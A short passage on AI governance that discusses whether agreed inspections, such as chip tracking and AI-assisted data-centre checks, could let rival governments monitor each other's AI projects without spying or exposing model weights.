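Inspections could let governments monitor each other's AI projects without stealing secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja propose tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, which could reveal a project's scale without exposing its weights. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival can easily become stealing its secrets, so agreed inspections might cause less friction than spying. But inspections would not shorten a lead. They would calm a government that had overestimated its rival, and could alarm one that learned it was 7 months behind and had no way to catch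 up.
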